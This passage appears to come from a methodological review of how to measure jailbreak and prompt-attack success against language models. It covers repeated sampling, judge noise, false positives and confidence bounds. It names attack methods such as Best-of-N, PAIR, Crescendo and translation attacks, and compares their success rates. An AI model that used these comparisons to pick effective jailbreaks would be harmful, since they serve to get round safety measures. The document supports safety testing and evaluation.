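| Beta, α = 1 and β = 9 | 0.09 | 53% | 92% | almost 0% |
| Beta, α = 0.1 and β = 0.9 | 0.5 | 26% | 41% | 1.3% |
| One case in ten at 100%, the rest at 0% | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, and Feng and colleagues both use this model to forecast results for more tries than they ran. Chen and colleagues' estimate can't do this because it needs at least k runs per case. For 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 tries. Their baseline forecast, which put each request's observed success rate into the any-of-k formula, was off by 12.0 percentage points on average. A forecast that combined the fitted α with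 the observed any-of-100 rate was off by 1.7 points.

The baseline does badly because it treats success as impossible for any request that had no successes in 100 tries. A request with a true rate of 1 in 500 has an 82% chance of producing no successes in 100 tries, but an 86% chance of producing at least one in 1,000. The baseline therefore forecasts too few successes, whereas a reader who puts the suite average into the formula will forecast too many. Kazdan and colleagues also suggest giving more runs to cases that rarely succeed. When k is large, it hardly matters whether a case succeeds 25% or 75% of the time, since it will almost certainly succeed at least once.

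The model's main weakness is its assumption that success rates follow a beta distribution. Under that distribution no case has a success rate of exactly zero, so the forecast always approaches 100% as k grows. If some attacks can never work, as in suite B, the forecast will eventually be too high. A single beta curve also can't represent two separate peaks between 0 and 1, and Freenor and colleagues suggest a mixture with one beta curve for each peak. Ten cases are too few to choose between such shapes. The average error of Feng and colleagues' forecasts rose from 1.7 points with all 159 requests to 2.9 with 40. They also warn that the fitted values describe only one set of requests and one combination of attack, model and judge. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who learn from earlier responses, because the model assumes that p stays the same from try to try.

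### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, February 2026) applies repeated runs to safety benchmarks. The method takes its name from electronics, where engineers use heat or vibration to bring out faults sooner. It stresses a model by repeating the same prompt and raising the temperature setting. The main result is a failure rate, the average share of responses to each prompt that a judge model (GPT-4o mini) did not label safe and coherent.

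Phase 1 calibrated the method on one small open model, Gemma 3N E4B. Its failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. Phase 2 compared four models (Gemma, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-4o) on about 90 new prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 benchmark. Phase 2A imitated an ordinary benchmark, with three responses per prompt at temperature 0. Phase 2B used the same prompts but collected 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

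Gemma and GPT-OSS looked almost equally safe in Phase 2A, with scores of 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. In Phase 2B at temperature 0, Gemma failed 19.5% of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8%. The repeated test changed the size of the gap between the two models but not their order. The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a failure.

| Responses counted as failures | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Gemma's rate divided by GPT-OSS's |
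|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| Harmful answers and missing refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Harmful answers, missing refusals and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Broadwater's headline figures use the last row. Most of GPT-OSS's failures there are gibberish, which made up 6.1% of its responses. Incoherent text is a product fault, but it doesn't help an attacker, so an attack success rate should exclude it. Many of Gemma's failures are also mild. The judge counted a missing refusal whenever a model answered a harmful request without explicitly declining it, even if the answer was safe and ethical in tone.

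Broadwater attributes the contrast between the two phases to the number of runs, but extra runs can't explain all of it. Going from three responses per prompt to 100 makes an average more precise but doesn't tend to raise or lower it. The Phase 2A score gives 1 point for a safe response, half a point for a missing refusal and 0 for harmful text or gibberish. The same scoring applied to the Phase 2B responses gives about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS, well below their Phase 2A scores. Chance is unlikely to produce gaps that large with 270 responses per model, so something else probably differed between the phases.

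Extra runs do affect the share of prompts with no failures, which fell for all four models. That share is one minus the any-of-k failure rate, so it tends to fall as k rises even if the model's behaviour doesn't change.

Temperature had no consistent effect in Phase 2. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8, and the other three models changed little. Gemma's failure rate depended more on the choice of prompts. At temperature 0 it was 5.5% on the calibration prompts and 19.5% on the comparison prompts, although Broadwater describes the two sets as having a consistent mix of categories.

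Broadwater estimates how many failures an operator should expect by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. This gives about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS. The average rate is the right measure for this purpose, even if the rate differs between prompts. But the estimate applies only to traffic that resembles the test prompts, and most users of a real product don't send a stream of risky requests.

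The method treats every response as an independent trial. Broadwater calls this a practical approximation and warns that shared server conditions could make responses more alike, which would make the calculated uncertainty too small. The calculated uncertainty is also too small for generalising to new prompts, because prompts differ and the 9,000 responses per model at temperature 0 come from only 90 of them.

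## How much of the variation comes from the judge?

Most repeated tests generate several responses to an attack and judge each one once. If the verdicts differ, the model may have given different answers, or the judge may have treated similar answers differently. To find out which, a tester needs to generate several responses to the same attack and judge each one more than once.

### Regenerating and rejudging

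The tester saves several responses to each case and runs the judge on each one several times. The rate at which verdicts on the same response disagree measures the judge's variation. Verdicts on different responses to the same case can also disagree because the model's responses differ, so the model's contribution is the amount by which their disagreement rate exceeds the first.

Suppose a jailbreak gets a plainly harmful answer 20% of the time, and the judge always counts these answers as successes. Another 20% of answers are borderline, and the judge counts each as a success half the time. The remaining 60% are refusals, which the judge never counts. The measured success rate is 30%. Two verdicts on the same response disagree 10% of the time, and two verdicts on different responses disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), so the judge accounts for 10/42 of the variation, or about a quarter,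 and the model for the rest.

A tester can use the same numbers to decide how to allocate a fixed number of verdicts. If the tester judges each of m responses r times, the variance of the estimated success rate is G/m + J/(mr). G is the variance across responses in the chance of being counted as a success, which is 0.16 here. J is the average variance of repeated verdicts on the same response, which is 0.05.

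| How the tester uses 100 verdicts | Typical error of the success rate |
|---|---|
| 100 responses, 1 verdict each | 5 points |
| 10 responses, 10 verdicts each | 13 points |
| 1 response, 100 verdicts | 40 points |

Sampling new responses reduces the variance from both the model and the judge, while judging the same responses again reduces only the judge's part. A tester estimating a success rate should therefore use most of the budget for new responses, and rejudge a subset to find out how noisy the judge is.

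*CyclicJudge* (2026) similarly splits the variance in answer-quality scores into parts due to the scenario, the generated response and the judge. The judge accounted for more of the variance than the response did for all five models tested. The scores measured general quality, so the variance in attack verdicts may divide differently.

### How often judges contradict themselves

When a model produces exactly the same text several times, the judge labels the same response repeatedly. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B repeated itself exactly on 154 requests, and Larsen's judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels on 9 of them. Llama 3.1 8B repeated itself exactly on 643 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels on only 1. Across all temperatures, the judge's labels differed for 0.44% of pairs of identical Llama responses and 3.61% of pairs of identical Qwen responses. The judge and its instructions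 were the same for both models, so a noise rate measured on one model's responses may not hold for another's.

Larsen ran this judge at the service's default temperature of 1. A lower temperature usually makes a judge more consistent but doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four commercial judges at temperature zero on comparisons of the kind used for model leaderboards. Verdicts on the same item varied at a rate of 0.13% for the most consistent judge and 5% to 10% for the least consistent. On close calls, the rate was about 40%.

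Other results vary just as widely. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle images and text, reran its judge three times on identical outputs and found very little variation for most models. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in individual quality scores to noise between repeated judgments of the same question. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because a small fluctuation that changes a numerical score often doesn't change a yes-or-no verdict. Because the results differ so much, testers have to measure the noise rate on their own judge and responses rather than take one from the literature.

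### Consistency for Attack Success

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis and colleagues make the strongest claims about judge noise in jailbreak tests. They tested four automated jailbreak methods (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The judges were two sizes of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

The measure Consistency for Attack Success counts a jailbreak prompt as successful only if all k verdicts are "harmful", so its average over prompts is an all-of-k rate. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks by success rate didn't change.

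Monteuuis and colleagues then varied the judge's temperature. At zero the curves were flat, meaning that prompts that passed once also passed all ten times. Raising the judge's temperature to 1 lowered the attack success rate by 15 to 54 points. Crescendo fell the most, with its all-of-ten rate dropping from 86% to 32%.

The flat curves strongly suggest that all ten verdicts were on one saved response. If the target model had written a new response for each verdict, some of those responses would probably have been refusals, and the curves would have sloped downwards even with a perfectly consistent judge. The experiment is good evidence that these judges are noisy, but it doesn't show how often the prompts would work again. Monteuuis and colleagues open their paper with a jailbreak prompt that succeeds in only five of ten attempts. Explaining that result would require generating several responses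 to the same prompt.

The paper also concludes that a single verdict overstates attack success, which doesn't follow from the drop alone. Requiring more harmful verdicts can only lower the number of attacks counted as successful, whether or not the responses are harmful. If a judge recognises a harmful response 95% of the time, that response passes ten independent checks only about 60% of the time. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the temperature effect. Its introduction says a higher judge temperature inflates the single-verdict ASR by up to 54 points, but its results section reports a fall of that size in the ASR when all ten verdicts must be harmful.

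Setting a judge's temperature to zero doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Suppose a judge gives a borderline response a 60% chance of the label "harmful". At temperature zero, it picks that label in all ten checks. At temperature 1, it does so only 0.6% of the time. A large number of borderline responses could therefore produce a gap like Crescendo's, even if the target model's responses stayed the same.

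The number of prompts is unclear. Monteuuis and colleagues attribute part of the spread between random seeds to a "small 10-prompt evaluation set", in which one changed verdict moves the result by 10 points. But in their appendix, they calculate confidence intervals from 1,000 prompts with five seeds each. If the Crescendo figures come from ten prompts with five seeds each, and all 50 results are treated as independent, the 95% intervals are about 74% to 93% at temperature zero and 21% to 46% at temperature 1. The fall between the two temperatures would still be clear, but the size of a 12-point drop would be very uncertain.

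Their advice that researchers need not report the target model's temperature is hard to accept, because nobody can reproduce a success rate without knowing it. They reason that this temperature changed the ASR by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction, and left the ranking of attacks intact. But 18 points is more than the smallest drop, 12 points, that they cite as a reason to report the number of verdicts. In Larsen's study, far more requests changed labels at temperature 1 than at temperature 0. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) sampled responses at temperature 2 to requests that models refuse under greedy decoding. Of these responses, 43% departed from the wording of the greedy refusal within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal phrase.

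### What happens when the judge changes

Rejudging with the same judge can't show whether different judges apply different standards. Larsen also had a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, label 35,005 of the responses that Claude 3.5 Haiku had labelled. The two agreed on 89.1%. Their disagreements mostly ran in one direction. Haiku labelled 940 responses as full compliance that Llama labelled as refusals, and the reverse happened only 6 times. Overall, Llama labelled 5.6% of the responses as full compliance, and Haiku labelled 8.3%.

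The differences are far larger when judges use different definitions of success. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests per model, using three judges: the keyword check for refusal phrases, a classifier that was trained on human preferences and gives each response a risk score, and the stricter language model, Qwen3-30B, which follows the scoring instructions of the StrongREJECT jailbreak benchmark. The table gives the ASR for three of the attacks and for unmodified requests, averaged over the three models.

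| Attack | Keyword check | Trained classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight attacks according to the keyword check and the classifier, and last according to Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal phrase, so the keyword check counts them as successes although they give no help. The classifier found no successes for the fictional story, so greater leniency alone doesn't explain why its results differ from Qwen3's.

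Some of the gap between these figures may come from which responses were judged, as well as from the verdicts themselves. When an attack produced several responses, the classifier judged only the one selected by a separate scoring model, while the keyword check and Qwen3 could each count a success in any of them.

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) removed this complication by giving the same responses to different judges. They ran 25 attack categories from the garak scanner against three models at temperature zero, three times each, and collected about 23,000 responses. Garak's own detectors, most of which look for fixed words or patterns, and the language model Grok-4.1 each judged the responses. Their verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories.

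Disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, so Erez and colleagues added a verifier, GPT-5.2, which judged the responses without seeing the other verdicts. Across the 22 categories, garak's detectors matched the verifier 72% of the time and Grok matched it 89% of the time. Garak's detectors did better than Grok in four categories, including one where they matched the verifier on 88% of responses and Grok on 79%. A majority vote of three language models matched it 88.1% of the time, slightly less than Grok alone. The best judge therefore depends on the attack, and adding more judges may not help.

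Erez and colleagues estimate the resulting uncertainty in ASR at up to ±33%. This range is an upper limit because they base it on how often Grok and the verifier disagree in a category, and opposite errors cancel out. For example, if Grok wrongly counts ten responses as successful attacks and misses ten real successes, its ASR matches the verifier's despite 20 disagreements.

Judges can also differ because they read different parts of a response. Some models print their reasoning before the final answer, and that reasoning may contain the forbidden help even when the answer is a refusal. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges the two parts separately and reports violations in the final answer apart from violations in either part. A tester whose adapter saves only the final answer can't judge the reasoning later.

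### How any-of-k counting multiplies false positives

A false positive is a failed attack that the judge counts as a success. If a judge makes this mistake on a share f of unsuccessful responses, and its mistakes are independent, a case where the attack never succeeds has a 1 − (1 − f)^k chance of at least one false positive in k responses. This is the any-of-k formula with the judge's false positive rate in place of the attack's success rate.

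| False positive rate per response | 1 response | 10 responses | 100 responses | 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

If a judge wrongly marks one in a hundred unsuccessful responses as successful, a suite in which every attack fails would show an any-of-100 rate of about 63%, because one error among a case's 100 responses is enough to count the case as a success. The average success rate would be only 1%.

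A judge's mistakes are rarely independent. If a judge always misreads the responses to one case in a hundred and no others, the any-of-k rate stays at 1% however many responses the tester collects. Most judges probably fall between this extreme and full independence, so the table shows how bad the problem can get rather than what to expect.

This makes it harder to interpret Nguyen and colleagues' test with 100 responses to each unmodified request. Measured success was 100% with the keyword check, 80% with the classifier and 50% with Qwen3. If Qwen3 scored all 100 responses and its errors were independent, a false positive rate of only 0.7% would produce that 50% with no real successes. The incoherent outputs contained words related to the request, which a judge could easily mistake for an answer. The informal manual estimate of 42% suggests that most of the successes were real. But it relied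 on the reviewer's subjective judgment, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the model and how much from the judge.

Human labels from a larger study show how serious the problem can be. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, ran five attack methods on four open models and used an automatic judge to pick out apparent successes. People then labelled 6,642 of these responses and found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so about 78% were false positives. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round, but its description of the ratings matches the counts.)

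Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, was the attack most exposed to this problem. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR, but it dropped to last place when Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful.

Four other judges were about as accurate as a coin flip on 2,746 of the labelled responses, half of them harmful. Judges may do better on ordinary test results, which include many plain refusals that they classify easily. The sample left these out because one automatic judge had already flagged every response in it. For the same reason, the sample can't show how many real successes that judge missed.

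### Checking a judge against human labels

A judge can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. A keyword detector always gives the same verdict on the same text, so it adds no noise. In the garak category with 97% disagreement, the scanner's own detectors matched the verifier on only 2% of responses. Rerunning the detectors on the same responses would have repeated the wrong verdicts.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found the same pattern with language models as judges. Two small models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score each time for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 92.3%. Yet the models' scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average score from nine human raters, where 1 would be a perfect match. The Llama judge scored answers 23 points too high on average. The human raters agreed closely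 with one another, with an average correlation of 0.967, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the gap between their scores and the models'. Tiwari studied general answer quality, using answers from a very small and old model, so the exact figures don't carry over to attack tests.

To check for this kind of error, a tester can have people label a random sample of the saved responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include responses that the judge counted as failures, because otherwise it can't reveal missed successes. The labels give two rates: the share of real successes that the judge catches (s) and the false positive rate (f). As Nguyen and colleagues set out, the measured success rate is then s × a + f × (1 − a), where a is the true rate. Solving for a gives

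a = (measured rate − f)/(s − f)

If a judge catches 90% of real successes, has a 4% false positive rate and reports a success rate of 12%, the corrected rate is (12 − 4)/(90 − 4), or about 9.3%. If it reports 5%, the corrected rate is about 1.2%. The correction matters most for attacks that rarely succeed, because false positives then make up most of the counted successes.

The tester needs the judge's error rates for each type of attack. Suppose attack A really succeeds 20% of the time and attack B 10%, and the judge detects 90% of successes for both. If its false positive rate is 1% on responses to A and 15% on responses to B, the measured success rates will be 18.8% for A and 22.5% for B, so the weaker attack will appear stronger.

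Any-of-k results need a different check, because even a tiny false positive rate matters when k is large. If people label 200 unsuccessful responses and the judge classifies all of them correctly, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, 78% of cases would have at least one false success among 100 independent responses. It is safer to have people read the flagged responses for each case until they confirm a success or have read them all. Schwinn and colleagues similarly recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

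Human labels have limits too. Erez and colleagues checked their verifier against 200 human labels and found 93% agreement, with 10 false positives and 4 missed successes, but the paper's first author was the only annotator. Labels also depend on the definition of success. Schwinn and colleagues were assessing the model's willingness to help, so they counted partial compliance and instructions that wouldn't work as harmful. A tester who wants to know whether an attacker would get usable help would label some of those responses as failures. The tester therefore has to write down a definition of success before labelling starts and give it to both the people and the judge.

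## How many runs are needed, and what do zero successes show?

Suppose the email attack fails in all ten runs, and the judge makes no mistakes. The observed success rate is 0%, but an attack with a true success rate of 10% would also fail all ten runs in about 35% of such tests. Testers therefore report an upper confidence bound, which is the highest true success rate reasonably compatible with the result.

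### The bound after zero successes

As in the any-of-k formula, an attack with success rate p fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that likelihood has fallen to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails in all ten runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 25.9%. An attack with a higher true success rate would have had less than a 5% chance of failing all ten times.

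The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The approximation is slightly too high for short tests and accurate enough above about 30 runs.

| Runs, all failures | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
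| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These bounds are one-sided because, after zero successes, only the upper limit on the rate is uncertain. Some software instead reports the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and gives 30.8% for ten runs. A tester who wants a one-sided bound with 99% confidence uses 0.01 and gets 36.9%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note on small medical trials, recommends an exact expression over the rule of three because the rule fixes the confidence level at 95%.

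Medical researchers have used the rule for decades, because a drug trial in which nobody suffers a particular side effect raises the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that zero recorded events don't show that a treatment is free of the effect, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule when a trial records no cases of a side effect, although the rule can suggest a higher frequency than the true one. Similarly, a bound of 25.9% means that ten runs are too few to rule out the email attack working a quarter of the time, not that it probably works that often.

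If the judge catches only 80% of real successes, the formula limits only the rate of *detected* successes. The tester has to divide that bound by 0.8 to get a bound on the rate of real successes. After 299 apparent failures, the bound is then about 1.25% instead of 1%.

Read in reverse, the table shows how many runs a tester needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. An attack with a 30% success rate takes 9 runs, one with a 10% rate takes 29, and one with a 1% rate takes 299.

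### Intervals when some runs succeed

When some runs succeed, the tester needs a lower limit on the true success rate as well as an upper one. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the same reasoning to set both. After three successes in ten runs, its lower limit is the rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

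The Wilson interval is an approximation that contains every rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. The standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. A common textbook method puts the observed share into that formula instead of p. After zero successes in ten runs, this gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the attack can never succeed.

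| Result | Clopper-Pearson 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 30.8% | 0% to 27.8% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 44.5% | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| 3 of 10 | 6.7% to 65.2% | 10.8% to 60.3% |
| 30 of 100 | 21.2% to 40.0% | 21.9% to 39.6% |

Over many tests, 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so they tend to be wider than necessary. Wilson intervals contain it about 95% of the time on average, but less often for some true rates. Clopper-Pearson is more cautious, so it is better for claiming that an attack rarely works, but either method is adequate for describing an attack that clearly works.

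The number of runs matters far more than the choice between the two methods. For an attack that succeeds about 30% of the time, a tester needs about 80 runs to estimate the rate to within 10 percentage points, and about 320 to get within 5.

### Repeats are not new cases

Everything so far concerns a single case. A tester who wants the average success rate over a population of attacks has two sources of error, because another selection of cases would have given a different average, and so would another set of runs of the same cases. With N cases and m runs of each, the variance of the suite's average is

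between-case variance/N + within-case variance/(N × m)

The between-case variance measures how much the true success rate p differs from case to case. The within-case variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the cases. Adding cases shrinks both terms, but adding runs per case shrinks only the within-case term. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) derives this formula for ordinary benchmarks, and *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives an equivalent one. Latif and colleagues apply the same split to 200 safety prompts with eight responses each.

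Suppose the between-case variance is 0.04 and the within-case variance is 0.05, which corresponds to an average success rate of 10%. The tester can make at most 500 calls to the system.

| Cases × runs per case | Standard error for the population of attacks | Standard error for the tested cases only |
|---|---|---|
| 500 × 1 | 1.3 points | 1.0 point |
| 100 × 5 | 2.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 50 × 10 | 3.0 points | 1.0 point |
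| 10 × 50 | 6.4 points | 1.0 point |

With 500 calls, running 50 cases ten times each gives a standard error of 3.0 points, and running 500 cases once each gives 1.3 points. Even unlimited runs of the 50 cases could not bring the standard error below 2.8 points.

New cases usually take more work than new runs because somebody has to write and check them, so a tester may have only 50. In that situation, Miller advises adding runs until the within-case variance divided by m is much smaller than the between-case variance, then stopping. In this example, going from one run per case to five cuts the total variance by 44%, and going from five to ten cuts the remaining variance by only 10%.

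Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove variation between runs, because this can turn it into variation between cases. In Miller's example, the questions' success probabilities at temperature 1 are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, every question with a probability above one half always succeeds and the rest always fail. The between-case variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single run stays the same, but repeating the runs no longer reduces any of it. Customers may also be using the system at a different temperature from the one tested.

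The last column of the table applies when the claim concerns only the tested cases. The first term of the formula then drops out, because the cases don't have to represent a wider population. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that benchmarks are rarely meant for such claims, and gives the exception of a driving theory test whose questions are all published in advance. A common exception in security testing is an operator who has just fixed 50 reported attacks and wants to know whether those 50 still work, so repeating them is the right use of the budget.

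NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, makes the same distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the larger set of similar questions. The usual shortcut of dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions gives valid confidence intervals for accuracy on the larger set, but needlessly wide ones for accuracy on the benchmark itself. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without differing significantly on the larger set.

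By the formula, one run per case is best for estimating a population average, but single runs don't show how the successes are spread over the cases and can't separate the two variances. A mixed design avoids this by covering many cases and repeating some of them. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for splitting a fixed budget in this way. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, the method gave narrower intervals on average than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. Results may vary differently in attacks than in coding tasks, so the size of the gain may differ too.

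More runs or cases cannot reduce the error from a condition that the tester hardly varied. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed leaderboards on which most models had run through only a few scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. They estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rankings depended partly on which scaffold each model had used, and more tasks would not have changed that.

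### The design effect

Survey statisticians express the cost of repetition as a design effect. If a tester runs each case m times and the intra-case correlation is ρ, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would estimate the population average equally precisely. In the example with variances of 0.04 and 0.05, ρ is 0.04/0.09, or 0.44. With ten runs per case the design effect is 5, so 500 runs spread over 50 cases estimate the average as precisely as single runs of 100 different cases. A tester who treated all 500 runs as independent would report a standard error of 1.3 percentage points instead of 3.0.

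The simplest remedy, which Miller recommends, is to average the runs of each case first and calculate the standard error from those averages. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models tell users what they want to hear, instead treated 8,830 responses as independent in its statistical tests, although they came from 350 prompts. The intra-case correlation was 0.171, which gives a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample size of about 1,716. As the paper acknowledges, its published confidence intervals were roughly 2.3 times too narrow. The responses to each prompt came from several models and settings, so repeated runs of a single configuration would probably have been more alike.

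Different cases can also be alike. A suite may contain twenty emails made from one template, and a defence that stops one will probably stop most of the others. Miller measured this effect on benchmarks with groups of related questions. On MGSM, which has the same school mathematics problems in several languages, accounting for the groups raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. A tester who uses template-based attacks should therefore count the templates as well as the cases.

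When a test finds no successes, the upper bound on the success rate depends on whether repeated runs are independent. Suppose a tester runs 72 cases (the number of scenarios in one published evaluation) ten times each and sees no success. If all 720 trials are independent, the 95% upper bound on the mean success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/720), or 0.42%. If repeating a case adds no information, there are only 72 observations and the bound is 4.1%, about ten times as high.

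Both numbers can be right because they apply to different rates. The 0.42% bound applies to the average success rate of the 72 tested cases, if every trial started fresh. It holds even if the cases have different success rates, but it doesn't apply to each case separately. One case that succeeds 25% of the time and 71 that never succeed would average 0.35%, which is within the bound, and ten failures in a row from that one case would be unremarkable. For the population from which the tester drew the cases, the safe bound is 4.1%. It allows for every attack in that population either always working or never working, in which case nine of each case's ten runs were redundant.

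For anything between these extremes, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends modelling the dependence directly, for example with the beta-binomial model, and warns against putting the effective sample size into the zero-success formula. The exact formula needs a whole number of independent trials, but the effective sample size is usually not a whole number and reproduces only the variance. The two methods give noticeably different bounds for the 72 cases.

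| Intra-case correlation | Effective sample size | Bound from effective sample size | Bound from beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.79% | 0.59% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 79 | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% | 4.1% |

A tester who sees no successes can't use the data to choose a row. Every run of every case had the same outcome, so the results don't show whether successes would have clustered in a few cases. The tester has to estimate the correlation from earlier tests of similar attacks, and without those should report the full range from 0.42% to 4.1%.

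### How far a null result should move an operator's beliefs

A confidence bound excludes some success rates, but an operator may want to know how much more confident to be that a system is acceptable. Kaur's preprint, published in July 2026, addresses this with a likelihood ratio. It compares two hypotheses about the rate of harmful responses: an elevated rate, and an acceptable rate that is half as high. The likelihood ratio of a null result over n independent trials is

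[(1 − elevated rate)/(1 − acceptable rate)]^n

The operator multiplies the odds that the rate is elevated by this ratio. Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench collection. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, and an operator who began with even odds should lower the probability of the elevated rate to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability should fall only to 44%. The change is smaller because a harm this rare would probably not appear in 520 prompts under either hypothesis.

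Kaur defines a test's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed testing budget. A null result over the whole budget gives the most reassurance a test can provide, but with 100,000 independent trials, even that result can't halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop building larger benchmarks for harms this rare and rely on other kinds of evidence.

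The preprint also tabulates the probability of false certification, where a model with harm rate p produces no harmful response in the whole test. This probability is again (1 − p)^n.

| True harm rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
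| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. It would almost certainly detect a harm rate of 1%, but it would miss a rate of 0.01% about four times in five.

Kaur's "claims ladder" uses these formulas to calculate how many trials a null result needs to support a given claim. The lowest rung is an upper confidence bound, which a tester can calculate from any number of trials. For the higher rungs, the number of trials needed depends on the elevated rate that the tester wants to argue against.

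| Claim after a null result | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the elevated rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| False certification stays below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

How strong the evidence must be depends on the stakes. An operator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe, and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should release it only if those odds fall to 1 to 100. At a rate of 1%, that takes 915 trials.

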